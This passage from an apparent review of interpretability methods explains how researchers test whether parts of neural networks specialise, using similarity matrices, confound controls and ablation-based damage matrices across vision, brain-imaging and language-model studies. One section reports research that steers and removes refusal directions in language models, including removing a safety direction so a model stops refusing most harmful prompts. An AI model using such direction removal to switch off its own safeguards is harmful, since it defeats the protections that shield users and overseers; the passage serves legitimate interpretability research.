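- **Correlation.** They compared a sub-network's activity on pairs of inputs that share one digit but differ in the other. If the activity depends mainly on the shared digit, the correlation is high.

In the retraining measure, Béna and Goodman passed the information from each sub-network through a bottleneck of five neurons, too few to carry much of the original image. With access to all 100 neurons of a sub-network, the retrained connections could classify the digit very accurately even if the sub-network's internal weights were random, because the activity still contained most of the image and the new connections could do the recognition themselves. Without the bottleneck, the measure would have shown what information was available in a sub-network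 rather than what the sub-network had computed.

They converted each measure into a score:

specialisation = (own digit − other digit) / (own digit + other digit)

Like the ratio of two means, this score doesn't show how large the underlying values are. Values of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.5, and so do 0.09 and 0.03. A sub-network that recognises both digits perfectly gets 0, as does one that recognises both equally badly. Béna and Goodman discussed this weakness and checked the raw values to make sure it did not affect their results.

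On the retraining and correlation measures, specialisation appeared only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained, or fewer than 100 of the 10,000 in each direction. The weight-mask score rose more gradually, but not by much until about 11% or fewer remained. These thresholds may be so low partly because a few connections can carry much more than the odd-or-even information the task requires.

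In the 2025 article, Béna and Goodman kept the correlation measure but replaced the other two. For the first new measure, they train a separate network to recognise a digit from one module's activity. For the second, they train a shared output on both modules, then remove one module and measure the loss of accuracy. The new score also corrects for chance, which is an accuracy of 0.1 with ten digits. An accuracy of 0.82 therefore becomes (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.8, and 0.28 becomes 0.2. The module's specialisation is the difference between the corrected values, 0.6.

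All three measures gave similar curves. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits. Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one gave information about the other. A low specialisation score may therefore reflect spare capacity or related inputs as much as the wiring.

Specialisation also changed over the several time steps these networks take to process a single input. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy images, it continued to fall at later steps, since each step brought new information worth sharing. A score from one step, or an average over all of them, can miss these changes. The same could apply to category profiles taken at a single token, though Béna and Goodman didn't study language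 models.

Their scores can also miss a division of labour. When each module had its own output, one module often made most of the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding module had to recognise both digits, so it scored as less specialised.

### Training networks to have separate clusters

The clusters of neurons in ordinary networks may be too entangled to specialise. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training a network to separate them helps. Its score, C, is the share of the squared weights in a layer that connect neurons within the same cluster. With k equal clusters and random weights, C is about 1/k. In an ordinary image classifier divided into two clusters, spectral clustering reached a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random clusters.

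The researchers then rewarded a high C during training. They fixed four clusters of equal size in advance and let the network adapt to them. A small transformer learned a simple arithmetic task perfectly with its clusters completely separate. They also trained image classifiers and adapted existing language models this way.

The researchers tested for specialisation by switching off one cluster at a time, and also by switching off all clusters except one. In the image classifier with separated clusters, some clusters were both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class. One could recognise trucks on its own, and accuracy on trucks collapsed without it. But clusters in the ordinary classifier also specialised in classes, so the specialisation can't be attributed to the separation. In the language model Gemma, adapted to chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised in any type of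 question, with or without separation.

There was a hint of a different effect in GPT-2, another language model. After ordinary training, three or four clusters could each predict the right answer alone for a large fraction of examples, but after training for separation, usually only one or two could. The clusters had become less interchangeable, but Golechha and colleagues did not find that they had specialized in different tasks.

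Separation made the processing of individual classes more compact. The researchers removed connections from the image classifiers until only those needed for a given class remained. The circuits left in the ordinary classifier had 61% more weights on average than those left in the separated one. The training had penalised only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so the penalised connections alone can't explain the difference.

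The small number of penalised weights may also help explain why specialisation did not increase, because the clusters could still exchange information through other layers. Golechha and colleagues suggest that the clusters may instead specialise in smaller or different sub-tasks than the image classes and question types tested. A matrix of those categories would not show such specialisation either, because its rows contain only the categories the researcher chose.

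## Ways to get low similarity without specialisation

Two categories can have very different profiles even if no part of the network is used for only one of them. The same units may be active in different patterns, or the network may perform the same computation in two places. A task may have several equally good circuits, and an analysis may find only one. Profiles that point in different directions may have the same effect on the output. The two categories' inputs may also differ in wording or format. A similarity matrix can look the same in all these cases, so each needs its own check.

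### Different patterns over the same units

The fusiform face area, a patch on the underside of the human brain, responds more strongly to faces than to other objects. The parahippocampal place area does the same for places, including houses. Some researchers regard both as specialised modules. *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) tested a different account, in which a wide stretch of cortex responds to every kind of object and only the pattern of activity differs from one kind to another.

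Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense images in a brain scanner, which measured activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. A category's profile was the list of responses from every voxel in the region whose response differed between categories. The researchers made one profile of each category from the even-numbered runs of the experiment and another from the odd-numbered runs. They then tested, for example, whether the even-run profile for chairs correlated more with the odd-run profile for chairs than with the one for shoes. The same-category correlation was higher in 96% of such comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

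This result alone is compatible with modules, because a face module and a house module would also produce different profiles. So Haxby and colleagues repeated each comparison without the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, and accuracy fell only to 94%. They also tested each supposed module on its own. Using only the voxels that responded most to faces, they identified the category with 83% accuracy and did better than chance for every category except shoes. Accuracy was 93% with only the house voxels. They concluded that the face and place areas belong to a larger system that represents all objects.

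Low correlations between categories rightly played little part in this argument. Before correlating the profiles, the researchers subtracted each voxel's average response over the eight categories, and this subtraction alone tends to make the correlations between categories negative. The evidence for the argument is that the face pattern recurred in new data, including in voxels that respond more to something other than faces.

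Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002) defended the idea that some regions are specialised. They reported that activity in the face and place areas was a poor guide to which of two other kinds of object a person was seeing. On this view, the face area's weak response to a chair may be a by-product that plays no part in recognising chairs. Cowell and Cottrell then trained an artificial network on six categories of photographs from an earlier brain study. Activity in its object-encoding layer gave results consistent with both sides' findings. Since one system can produce both, neither finding settles whether the face area is specialised. Haxby and colleagues left open how brain damage can impair face recognition in particular if so much of the cortex carries information about faces.

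Overlapping patterns can also produce clear blocks in a similarity matrix. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* compared categories by their predicted activity over nearly the whole visual cortex. The categories formed three groups with a Q of 0.35 (the maximum for three equal groups is 0.67), even though no single region represented any category alone.

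In an artificial network, a researcher can check for shared units by measuring how active one category's selected units are for the other category. Suppose the top 1% of units for arithmetic have a mean activation of 3.0 on arithmetic, and none of them is in the top 1% for Spanish. The Jaccard index is then 0. But their mean activation on Spanish could be 0.1, which would mean they are barely active, or 2.5, which would mean both categories activate them strongly.

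A researcher can also leave out the selected units, as Haxby and colleagues did. If the remaining units still distinguish the categories, the difference is not confined to the supposed modules. But in a large network the remaining units are likely to distinguish the categories even if the network has specialised parts, because traces of the input reach many neurons that don't affect the answer. The test therefore gives better evidence of distributed activity than of distributed processing.

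### The same computation done twice

A network might contain two separate adders, one for each place where numbers enter. Their parts would not overlap, although they do the same work. The double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues, which compute a + b and c + d, turned out this way. The researchers found the weights for each sum by learning a mask, which works as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
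2. Give each weight i an adjustable number lᵢ. The probability of keeping the weight is 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ)), and it starts at 0.9.
3. Randomly keep or remove each weight according to its probability, and run the network on one sub-task only.
4. Adjust the numbers to reduce the error on this sub-task plus a penalty, α × (l₁ + l₂ + …), and repeat from step 3.
5. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

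The penalty pushes every probability down, so only weights that reduce the error on the sub-task should be kept. Each weight is either kept unchanged or removed, because rescaling weights could give the network a new function. An on-off choice has no useful gradient, so the method computes the output with the on-off values and the adjustments with a smooth approximation.

The result depends on α. If α is too low, both masks keep unneeded weights, and the sub-tasks seem to share more than they do. If it is too high, the mask loses weights that the sub-task needs. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the whole task, raising α until accuracy started to drop, and then lowering it slightly.

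They had designed double addition to encourage sharing. Both sums involve the same operation on numbers from the same range, so a network could learn one adder and send both pairs of numbers through it. Only the input and output neurons differ. For comparison, they trained other networks to add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output neurons for both operations and an extra input that specifies which one to perform. They then removed one sub-task's weights and measured accuracy on the other:

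| Weights removed | Accuracy measured on | Feedforward network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sum | Second sum | 94% | 100% |
| Second sum | First sum | 92% | 99% |
| Addition | Multiplication | 69% | 6% |
| Multiplication | Addition | 20% | 1% |

Removing one adder left the other almost intact, while removing either addition or multiplication badly damaged the other. In these networks, whether two tasks shared weights depended more on where their numbers entered and left the network than on the operation performed. A researcher who inferred different functions from separate weights, and the same function from shared weights, would be wrong in both cases.

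The Jaccard index between addition and multiplication was low partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights. The index can't exceed 1/3.8, or about 0.26, for sets that differ this much in size. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the intersection by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1 when one set contains the other.

The network would also appear to have separate adders if the method couldn't detect sharing. To rule this out, Csordás and colleagues copied the first sum's input and output weights to the second sum, so that the middle layers could no longer distinguish the two. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. Masking might also create new functions, since other researchers have found working sub-networks inside random weights. To test this, Csordás and colleagues applied the masks to only about half of a network's layers and left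 the rest whole. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, so the masked layers still seemed to do their original job. The one exception was a very large double-addition network, but a smaller version behaved normally.

Similar duplication appeared, beyond the experiment with sums, when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits under 11 different rearrangements of the pixels, one after another. Only the first layer has to undo a rearrangement, so the later layers could be the same for all 11 tasks. Instead, a new task shared fewer than 20% of its weights with earlier ones for as long as the network had free weights. It shared more only when the free weights ran out, or when the researchers started the search with a strong bias towards weights already in use. Low overlap can therefore reflect spare capacity. Csordás and colleagues also found that the share of common weights changes with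 the size of the network, which is a reason for caution when comparing overlaps between a small and a large model.

They suggest that networks duplicate work because moving information is hard to learn. A network can reuse an adder only if numbers from different places reach it in the same form, but the weights that move the numbers also tend to change their representation.

Duplication can even separate easy and hard examples of one task. The researchers trained a transformer on mathematics problems of all difficulties, then learned a mask using only the easy ones. When the network kept only the weights the mask selected, its accuracy on the hard problems dropped, even though both kinds of problem follow the same rules. A similarity matrix with a row for each difficulty level might suggest two modules, but the network may only have learned some cases separately.

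Researchers can check for duplication directly by running one part on the other category's inputs. Csordás and colleagues did this in effect when they copied the input and output weights. The middle layers then receive the second pair of numbers in the same form as the first, so the first adder can compute both sums. When the parts' functions are unknown, researchers would have to find a way to translate one category's inputs into the form the other category's part takes. If the part then gives correct answers, the two parts do the same computation, but wrong answers could be due to a bad translation.

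### Several circuits for one task

In the double-addition networks, Csordás and colleagues also removed the middle-layer weights selected for one sum but left the input and output layers whole. The network still computed both sums with about 90% accuracy, a result they could not fully explain. The mask had found weights sufficient for the sum, but the middle layers apparently contained others that could replace them. When the researchers kept only the input and output weights that the full task needs, the replacement mostly stopped working, and the feedforward network's accuracy on the affected sum was 7% or 8%.

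An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuits are identifiable, using networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Mahale also found many circuits with little overlap for a single task in GPT-2 small, a much larger network.

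The number of valid circuits can grow very quickly when neurons are interchangeable. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and either of two neurons can do each step. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different ten-neuron circuits work. Two chosen at random share five neurons on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 5/15 = 0.33. With three interchangeable neurons per step, there are 59,049 circuits and the typical index is about 0.20.

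Suppose two categories use this network identically, but a researcher searches for one circuit per category and finds an overlap of 0.33. Circuits found from different samples of the first category may also overlap by only 0.33, in which case the low reliability ceiling reveals the problem. But the search might consistently pick the same neuron from each pair on the first category's data, and consistently pick the other neuron for about half of the steps on the second category's data. Each category's circuit would then be reproducible, giving a ceiling of 1, while the overlap between categories would still be 0.33.

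High reliability is not enough to show that a circuit is unique. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same pair of image classes, the masks had an average Jaccard index of 0.93. They took this as a sign that the method is stable, and noted that redundant weights would lower the index even for a perfectly stable method. But a search that always starts from the same place could keep finding the same circuit even if several others would work.

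To test whether two circuits are interchangeable, a researcher can run each category with only the other category's circuit. In the example above, both circuits would give correct answers for both categories despite their low overlap. The addition and multiplication masks fail this test, so they don't describe the same mechanism. With only the addition weights, the feedforward network added perfectly but got 0% of multiplications right, and it mostly added the numbers instead.

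A circuit found for one category may fail on a second even if it contains the computation they share, because it may lack the step that reads the second category's inputs. One can also delete the circuit and search again. If the network still performs the task, it has more than one working circuit, and any measure of overlap between categories should include all of them.

### Different directions with the same effect

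When profiles are directions in a layer's activity, two profiles with a low cosine may not differ much in their effects. Suppose a layer in a language model has two neurons with activities x and y, the model's tendency to refuse a request is x + y, and the tone of its reply depends on x − y. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. But moving the activity one unit along either direction raises the tendency to refuse by 1, and the two directions differ only in their effect on tone.

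Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found something similar in real models. They collected 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline or question from four existing datasets. Some ask for harmful content. Others are incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or treat it as a person. One set tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each set, they computed a direction by subtracting the model's mean activity on benign prompts from its mean activity on the prompts in the set.

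Joad and colleagues describe cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between these directions as typical for Gemma-2-9B, but the values vary widely. Of the 55 pairs, 18 are in that range, 26 are above it and 11 are below it. The highest cosine was 0.92, for hate speech and help with crimes. The lowest was −0.06, for incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A clustering algorithm put the safety-related sets in one group and the four sets of impossible or unclear requests in the other. The cosines average 0.69 within these groups and 0.42 across them. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, because directions estimated from different prompts in the same set had cosines of 0.97 to 0.99.

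The size of these cosines is hard to interpret because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the same pool of benign prompts, which can by itself give unrelated categories a cosine of 0.5. An average of 0.42 across groups therefore may not reflect any common processing. A researcher who saw only the matrix could conclude that the model has at least two separate refusal mechanisms.

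Joad and colleagues then strengthened each direction while the model answered 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that it normally refused half of each set. At the highest strength, it refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. Results in two other models were mostly similar, but the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama-3-8B and almost none in Qwen-7B. In a related test, strengthening randomly chosen autoencoder features changed refusals much less, so the effect is not just a result of disturbing the model.

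When refusal rates are close to 100%, any directions that promote refusal will look alike. At a lower strength, Gemma refused 47% of the benign prompts when steered with the direction for incomplete requests, and 100% with the directions for hate speech, crime and professional advice. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the curves remain distinguishable at moderate strengths, though they have a similar shape. Their results are better evidence that the directions all increase refusal than that they increase it equally.

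The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the model gave for not helping. When asked for help with a theft, Gemma might reply that it is only a text-based AI, that it doesn't understand the question, or that stealing is wrong, depending on the direction. Another language model sorted 25 replies per direction by type. With the direction for treating the model as a person, all of Gemma's replies cited its limitations, and with the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. The replies matched the directions less closely in Llama, where the direction for treating the model as a person most often produced safety-related refusals.

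Removing a direction derived from safety refusals gave evidence of some real separation. Afterwards, Gemma refused at most 15% of the safety-related prompts it had previously refused. For the four sets of impossible or unclear requests, it still refused 34% to 45%. If all refusals depended on this one direction, refusals in those four sets should have fallen about as far as the safety refusals did.

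This is only half of a double dissociation. In the opposite test, removing any of the four non-safety directions from Gemma stopped fewer than 5% of refusals of either kind. Most directions from a single safety-related set had just as little effect, so the effect depends heavily on which prompts a direction comes from. A direction estimated from a mixture of all the sets suppressed refusals far more broadly, which suggests that the different kinds of refusal share a component.

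For each set of refused prompts, the researchers also ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how much more often they were active on those prompts than on benign ones. In one layer, any two sets shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, while random selections from the 16,384 features would share about 61. Incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous shared 849, although their directions had a cosine of −0.06. The overlap may be inflated, since features that are never active score zero for every set and could fill the lower part of each list. Even so, the contrast shows that a conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of profile.

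*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that directions at right angles can still depend on each other when a researcher intervenes on them. Suppose x and y are the activations along two such directions, and a later neuron outputs x + y − 3 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. When x and y are both 2, the neuron outputs 1, and setting y to 0 lowers the output to 0. But if x has already been set to 0, setting y to 0 has no effect. The paper proposes a stricter definition of independence that covers such nonlinear effects, and finds refusal directions that meet it. Several distinct mechanisms may therefore exist, but the angle between two directions is not enough to identify them.

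To check whether directions with low similarity are separate mechanisms, a researcher should compare their effects as well as the angles between them. This means strengthening or removing each direction by several amounts, avoiding amounts at which every direction gives the same result, and measuring more than one aspect of the output. If two directions have the same effects throughout, the researcher needs some other justification for calling them separate mechanisms. The researcher can test whether they are independent by removing one and measuring whether the other still has its full effect.

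### Differences in the inputs

Categories usually differ in more than the processing a researcher wants to study. Arithmetic problems may be short and full of digits, while questions about people may be long and written in ordinary sentences. Neurons that detect digits or sentence structure will then make the two profiles differ, even if the network uses the same parts for the reasoning in both categories.

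The most informative control is to vary the task and the format separately. Suppose a researcher writes addition problems and comparison problems ("Which is larger?") both in digits and in words. These invented similarities show what each explanation predicts:

| Pair of profiles | If profiles follow the task | If profiles follow the format |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different format | 0.40 | 0.05 |
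| Different task, same format | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Different task, different format | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If a study's addition problems are always in digits and its comparison problems always in words, it measures only the last row, where the two explanations predict the same value. The result can't distinguish between them, however low the similarity.

Haxby and colleagues used this design to rule out explanations based on simple properties of their pictures, such as brightness and contrast. In data from an earlier study, they compared responses to photographs of faces, houses and chairs with responses to line drawings of the same categories. They could identify the right category from the profiles across formats in 96% of comparisons, even after excluding the voxels that responded most strongly to either category. The patterns are therefore unlikely to reflect only features of photographs, although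 drawings and photographs of a chair still share its outline.

Differences in topic could also produce low similarity, so topic needs to be controlled for. Joad and colleagues labelled their prompts with 18 subject areas and found that every kind of refusal covered many of them. They also rewrote the prompts used to compute a direction, keeping the topic the same but changing the likely reason for refusing. When they turned harmful requests into requests the model can't fulfil, the new direction raised the number of replies citing the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of harmful requests had no such effect. Three rewrites that turned other prompts into harmful requests raised the number of safety-related replies from 26 to between 30 and 33, an increase that could be partly due to chance. Topic therefore probably doesn't fully explain the directions, but the evidence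 that they follow the reason for refusing comes largely from one of the six rewrites.

Similarity may depend more on the dataset than on the topic. For two of the seven safety-related sets, the prompts to refuse and the benign prompts came from the same dataset. The directions for these two sets have average cosines of 0.24 and 0.12 with the four non-safety directions. For the other five, whose benign prompts came from a different dataset, the average is 0.51. Subtracting one dataset from another also captures differences in length and phrasing, which all the directions made this way could share. Alternatively, the two sets might contain purer examples of safety refusals. Matching the benign prompts to each set's style would help to distinguish between these explanations.

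Text length can affect a category's profile even if the wording is similar. Suppose the first token of every text causes unusual activity in some neurons. That token has a weight of a tenth in the mean for a text of 10 tokens, but only a hundredth for a text of 100. Two categories that differ only in length would then have different profiles. To avoid this, researchers can cut texts to the same length or compare activity at matching positions.

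If the inputs can't be matched, a researcher can measure their similarity and correct for it statistically. Each pair of categories then has three values: the similarity of the profiles (s), whether the categories belong to the same group (g), and the similarity of the inputs (t), such as the overlap in vocabulary. If r with two letters is the correlation of those values over all pairs, the correlation between s and g after accounting for t is

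partial correlation = (r_sg − r_st × r_gt) / √[(1 − r_st²)(1 − r_gt²)]

Suppose profile similarity correlates at 0.6 with group membership and 0.7 with vocabulary overlap, and vocabulary overlap correlates at 0.7 with group membership. The partial correlation between profile similarity and group membership, controlling for vocabulary overlap, is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51 = 0.22, so most of the apparent group structure could come from vocabulary. A label-permutation test shows whether this partial correlation is larger than expected by chance. Han and colleagues also control for prompt similarity in their comparison of 46 tasks.

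Correcting for input similarity removes only the part of the confound that the researcher has measured. Vocabulary overlap misses differences in sentence structure, and a noisy measure leaves some of the confound in place. The correction can also remove too much. Spanish and French differ in vocabulary by nature, so correcting for vocabulary may hide a real difference in how a network processes the two languages.

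## Testing specialisation by damaging the network

A similarity matrix doesn't show whether the network needs the units it compares. To find out, researchers remove the units selected for one category and measure how much performance drops on every category. These drops form a damage matrix, with one row for each set of removed units and one column for each category tested.

### Making a damage matrix

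Take an invented network that answers arithmetic problems and Spanish questions, both with 90% accuracy. A researcher would fill in the first row like this:

1. Select the 100 units that seem to matter most for arithmetic.
2. Ablate them, for example by setting their activations to zero on every input.
3. Measure accuracy on arithmetic and on Spanish, using examples that played no part in the selection.
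4. Restore these units, ablate 100 random units instead, and measure both accuracies again. Repeat this with many random sets and take the average.
5. Subtract the accuracies in step 3 from those in step 4.

Each entry of the matrix is therefore

damage(A → B) = accuracy on B without random units − accuracy on B without A's units

Suppose accuracy is 40% on arithmetic and 84% on Spanish after removing the arithmetic units, and 86% on both after removing 100 random units. The first row is then 46 and 2 points. Accuracy on Spanish is 6 points lower than in the intact network, but removing random units would lower it by 4 points anyway. The researcher then repeats the steps with the units for Spanish.

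Comparing against a single random set of neurons can be misleading. When Armstrong and colleagues removed random neurons from their smallest model, its accuracy on mathematical word problems rose from 30.7% to 36.0%, which they attributed to sampling variability. Removing the code neurons instead lowered accuracy to 18.7%, which is 12.0 points below the intact model but 17.3 points below the model with random neurons removed.

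Accuracy can also fail to show damage, because a model may still choose the right answer but with much less confidence. For languages, Armstrong and colleagues instead measure the loss −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If p is 0.5 after random neurons are removed and 0.1 after the Spanish neurons are removed, the losses are 0.69 and 2.30, and the damage is the difference, 1.61.

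### Single and double dissociations

With two categories, the matrix has four entries. Here are three invented outcomes, in percentage points:

| Outcome | Arithmetic units removed: damage to arithmetic | Arithmetic units removed: damage to Spanish | Spanish units removed: damage to arithmetic | Spanish units removed: damage to Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation | 46 | 2 | 3 | 41 |
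| Single dissociation | 46 | 2 | 38 | 41 |
| General harm | 46 | 43 | 40 | 41 |

A single dissociation is weak evidence of specialisation because one category may be more fragile. If arithmetic takes many exact steps, almost any damage could ruin it, and removing the "arithmetic units" would harm arithmetic and spare Spanish even if both categories use them. Fragility can't explain a double dissociation, in which removing the Spanish units also harms Spanish and spares arithmetic.

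Unequal amounts of damage can still imitate a double dissociation. Suppose both categories draw on one pool of units. Spanish suffers early as the pool shrinks, while arithmetic holds up for longer and then collapses:

| Units removed | Damage to arithmetic | Damage to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| A small part of the pool ("Spanish units") | 10 | 30 |
| Most of the pool ("arithmetic units") | 80 | 50 |

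Each set harms its own category more than the other category, although the network has no separate parts. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact and notes that it is rather easy to produce in neural networks. Comparing entries within each column reveals the artefact, because the second set harms both categories more than the first does. In a convincing double dissociation, each diagonal entry is the largest in its row and column, and the other entries are close to zero. The text categories of Pochinkov and colleagues fail the column test, because removing the patent neurons harmed chemistry as much as removing the chemistry neurons did.

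Removing equal numbers of units makes the artefact less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the units in one set may be more important. Researchers can check for it by varying the size of each set and plotting the damage to both categories.

### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

To ablate a unit, a researcher has to replace its activation with some other value, and the choice can change the matrix. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the unit's average over a collection of inputs, and counterfactual ablation uses its activation on one other input. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every Spanish text and 0 on texts from three other categories:

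| Ablation | Change on Spanish texts | Change on other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3 | 0 |
| Mean over all four categories (0.75) | −2.25 | +0.75 |
| Mean over Spanish texts (3) | 0 | +3 |
| Counterfactual from the same category | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a neuron only indicates that the text is Spanish. Zero ablation shows whether the network's performance on Spanish depends on that neuron. Replacing its activation with one from another Spanish text, a counterfactual from the same category, can't show this, because the new activation also indicates Spanish. Using the mean activation over Spanish texts might even harm arithmetic, which never uses the neuron, by adding a false sign of Spanish to arithmetic problems.

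Zero is a natural value for this neuron, but not for one with an activation of 5.2 on arithmetic and 4.8 on Spanish. Later layers may have adapted to a value near 5. Setting the neuron to zero could then harm performance on both categories, although it carries little information about either. Mean ablation would set it to 5.0, changing its activation on each category by only 0.2.

Mean ablation can create combinations of activations that never occur. For example, if two neurons' activations are (1, 0) on half of inputs and (0, 1) on the other half, mean ablation sets them to (0.5, 0.5). Counterfactual ablation avoids this by copying both activations from another real input. However, it leaves whatever the two inputs have in common unchanged, so it misses the neurons' role in processing those shared features, as does a profile built from minimal pairs.

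The selection method also matters here. If a researcher picks neurons that are silent outside one category, zeroing them can't change the network's output on the other categories. The zeros off the diagonal then follow from the selection, and only the damage on the diagonal gives new information.

### Faces and objects in one network

*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) is an influential example of the damage test in vision. The researchers trained a network to recognise both faces (1,714 people) and objects (423 kinds), without building in any division between the two tasks. They then removed filters, which are groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern anywhere in an image. For each task, they selected the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal harmed performance most.

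Removing this network's face filters lowered its accuracy on faces from 92.5% to 30.5%, and removing its object filters lowered its accuracy on objects from 52.3% to 21.2% (Miao and Dobs, 2025, *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*). The loss for faces is twice as large in percentage points, but the relative losses are close, at 67% and 60%. A damage matrix in percentage points can therefore exaggerate the difference between categories that start from different accuracies.

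The researchers chose filters by how much removing them harmed performance, so large losses on the diagonal were expected. The stronger evidence for specialisation is that the face and object filters were largely distinct, and that removing the face filters selectively impaired face recognition. Dobs and colleagues conjecture that training on several tasks leads to specialisation in brains too.

Selecting filters by their activity alone would have given a different set. In *Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (2025), Lado and Dobs ranked this network's filters by four common measures of how much more strongly they respond to faces than to other things. Ignoring the sign, the strongest correlation between any of these rankings and the ranking by damage was only 0.29. Classifiers could identify people about equally well from the activity of 96 filters, whichever measure had selected them. All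 four sets therefore contained information about faces, but the network may not have relied on them equally.

Activity predicted the effects of damage better in a different test. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, silenced whole groups of face-selective units in another vision network. The more strongly a category activated the group, the more its recognition tended to suffer (r = −0.61). The two results are compatible, because activity may predict which categories depend on a large group without showing which units in the group they depend on.

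### Language neurons chosen by activity or by relevance

The dispute over language-specific neurons is about the same difference. LAPE, Tang and colleagues' method, selects neurons that are likely to be active in one language and unlikely to be in others. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) proposes selecting them by relevance, an estimate of how much each neuron contributes to the output. The method divides the output score among the neurons of the previous layer, then works backwards one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. It picks neurons whose relevance in one language is concentrated in a small number of texts. These are only candidates, which Le and Li then test by zero ablation.

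They tested both methods on Llama-2-7B, a language model, with a multiple-choice exam in each of three languages. The intact model's accuracy was 45.8% in English, 34.7% in Chinese and 37.2% in Vietnamese. Le and Li also removed equally many random neurons but didn't subtract the effect. Subtracting it gives this damage matrix, in percentage points:

| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
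|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE, English | −3.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| LAPE, Chinese | −2.1 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | −0.7 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| CRANE, English | 7.7 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 0.1 | −1.5 | 2.6 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 9.7 | 4.5 | 13.7 |

All the LAPE entries are negative, so removing these neurons did less harm than removing random ones. This may be because neurons tied to one language are fairly inactive overall, whereas a random set includes some that the model uses all the time. In this test, a neuron's preference for a language did not predict how much damage removing it would do.

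CRANE found neurons that affect performance, but its matrix doesn't show a double dissociation. Damaging the English neurons hurt performance in Vietnamese slightly more than in English, and damaging the Vietnamese neurons hurt English more than damaging the English neurons did. Damaging the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese less than damaging random ones. Some of these differences could be noise. The Chinese test also had little room to show damage, because the intact model scored only ten points above the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options.

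Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive, and report that CRANE beats the other methods consistently on a score they call LangSpec-F1. It combines two fractions:

precision = own damage / (own damage + largest damage to another language)

recall = own damage / original accuracy

LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Damage here means the loss relative to the intact model, with any improvement counted as zero. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English, so precision is 0.58, recall is 0.40 and the score is 0.47. But a set of neurons can score well without being selective. If all languages start at the same accuracy and removing the set reduces them all to zero, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.67. The English neurons score 0.33, although removing them lowered both English and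 Vietnamese by 24% of their original accuracy. CRANE's Chinese neurons score 0.08, below the 0.15 for random neurons, so CRANE's advantage was not consistent.

Tang and colleagues found that removing LAPE neurons harmed the target language. Le and Li found little effect on a multiple-choice exam, which could miss damage to fluent writing, but they also found little effect when they rated the model's answers to open questions. When they removed the same sets of neurons from the chat version of the model, removing the CRANE neurons for English lowered the rating of Vietnamese answers from 7.0 to 3.2 out of 10, while removing those for Vietnamese lowered it only to 4.9. Their study covered one model family and three languages. It is good evidence that neurons can activate more for a language without being important to the model's performance in it, but much weaker evidence that CRANE isolates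 the parts for each language.

### Keeping only the selected part

Ablating a part tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, a researcher keeps the part and ablates everything else. A part can pass one test and fail the other:

| Arrangement | Remove the part | Keep only the part |
|---|---|---|
| One of two interchangeable adders | Task survives | Task survives |
| One of several steps in a calculation | Task fails | Task fails |
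| A complete adder with no substitute | Task fails | Task survives |

A part that is necessary for addition could be a complete adder or just one step that many tasks need. Testing whether the part is sufficient for addition doesn't show on its own that the network normally uses it, because an unused spare would also pass.

Shi and colleagues ran a sufficiency test on their small networks, which learned the rules a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) for pairs of seven-digit binary numbers. They set each weight to zero in turn and scored it for each rule by the squared change in that rule's output. Then, for one rule at a time, they kept the top-scoring quarter of the weights in every layer, except any with practically no effect, and set all the others to zero.

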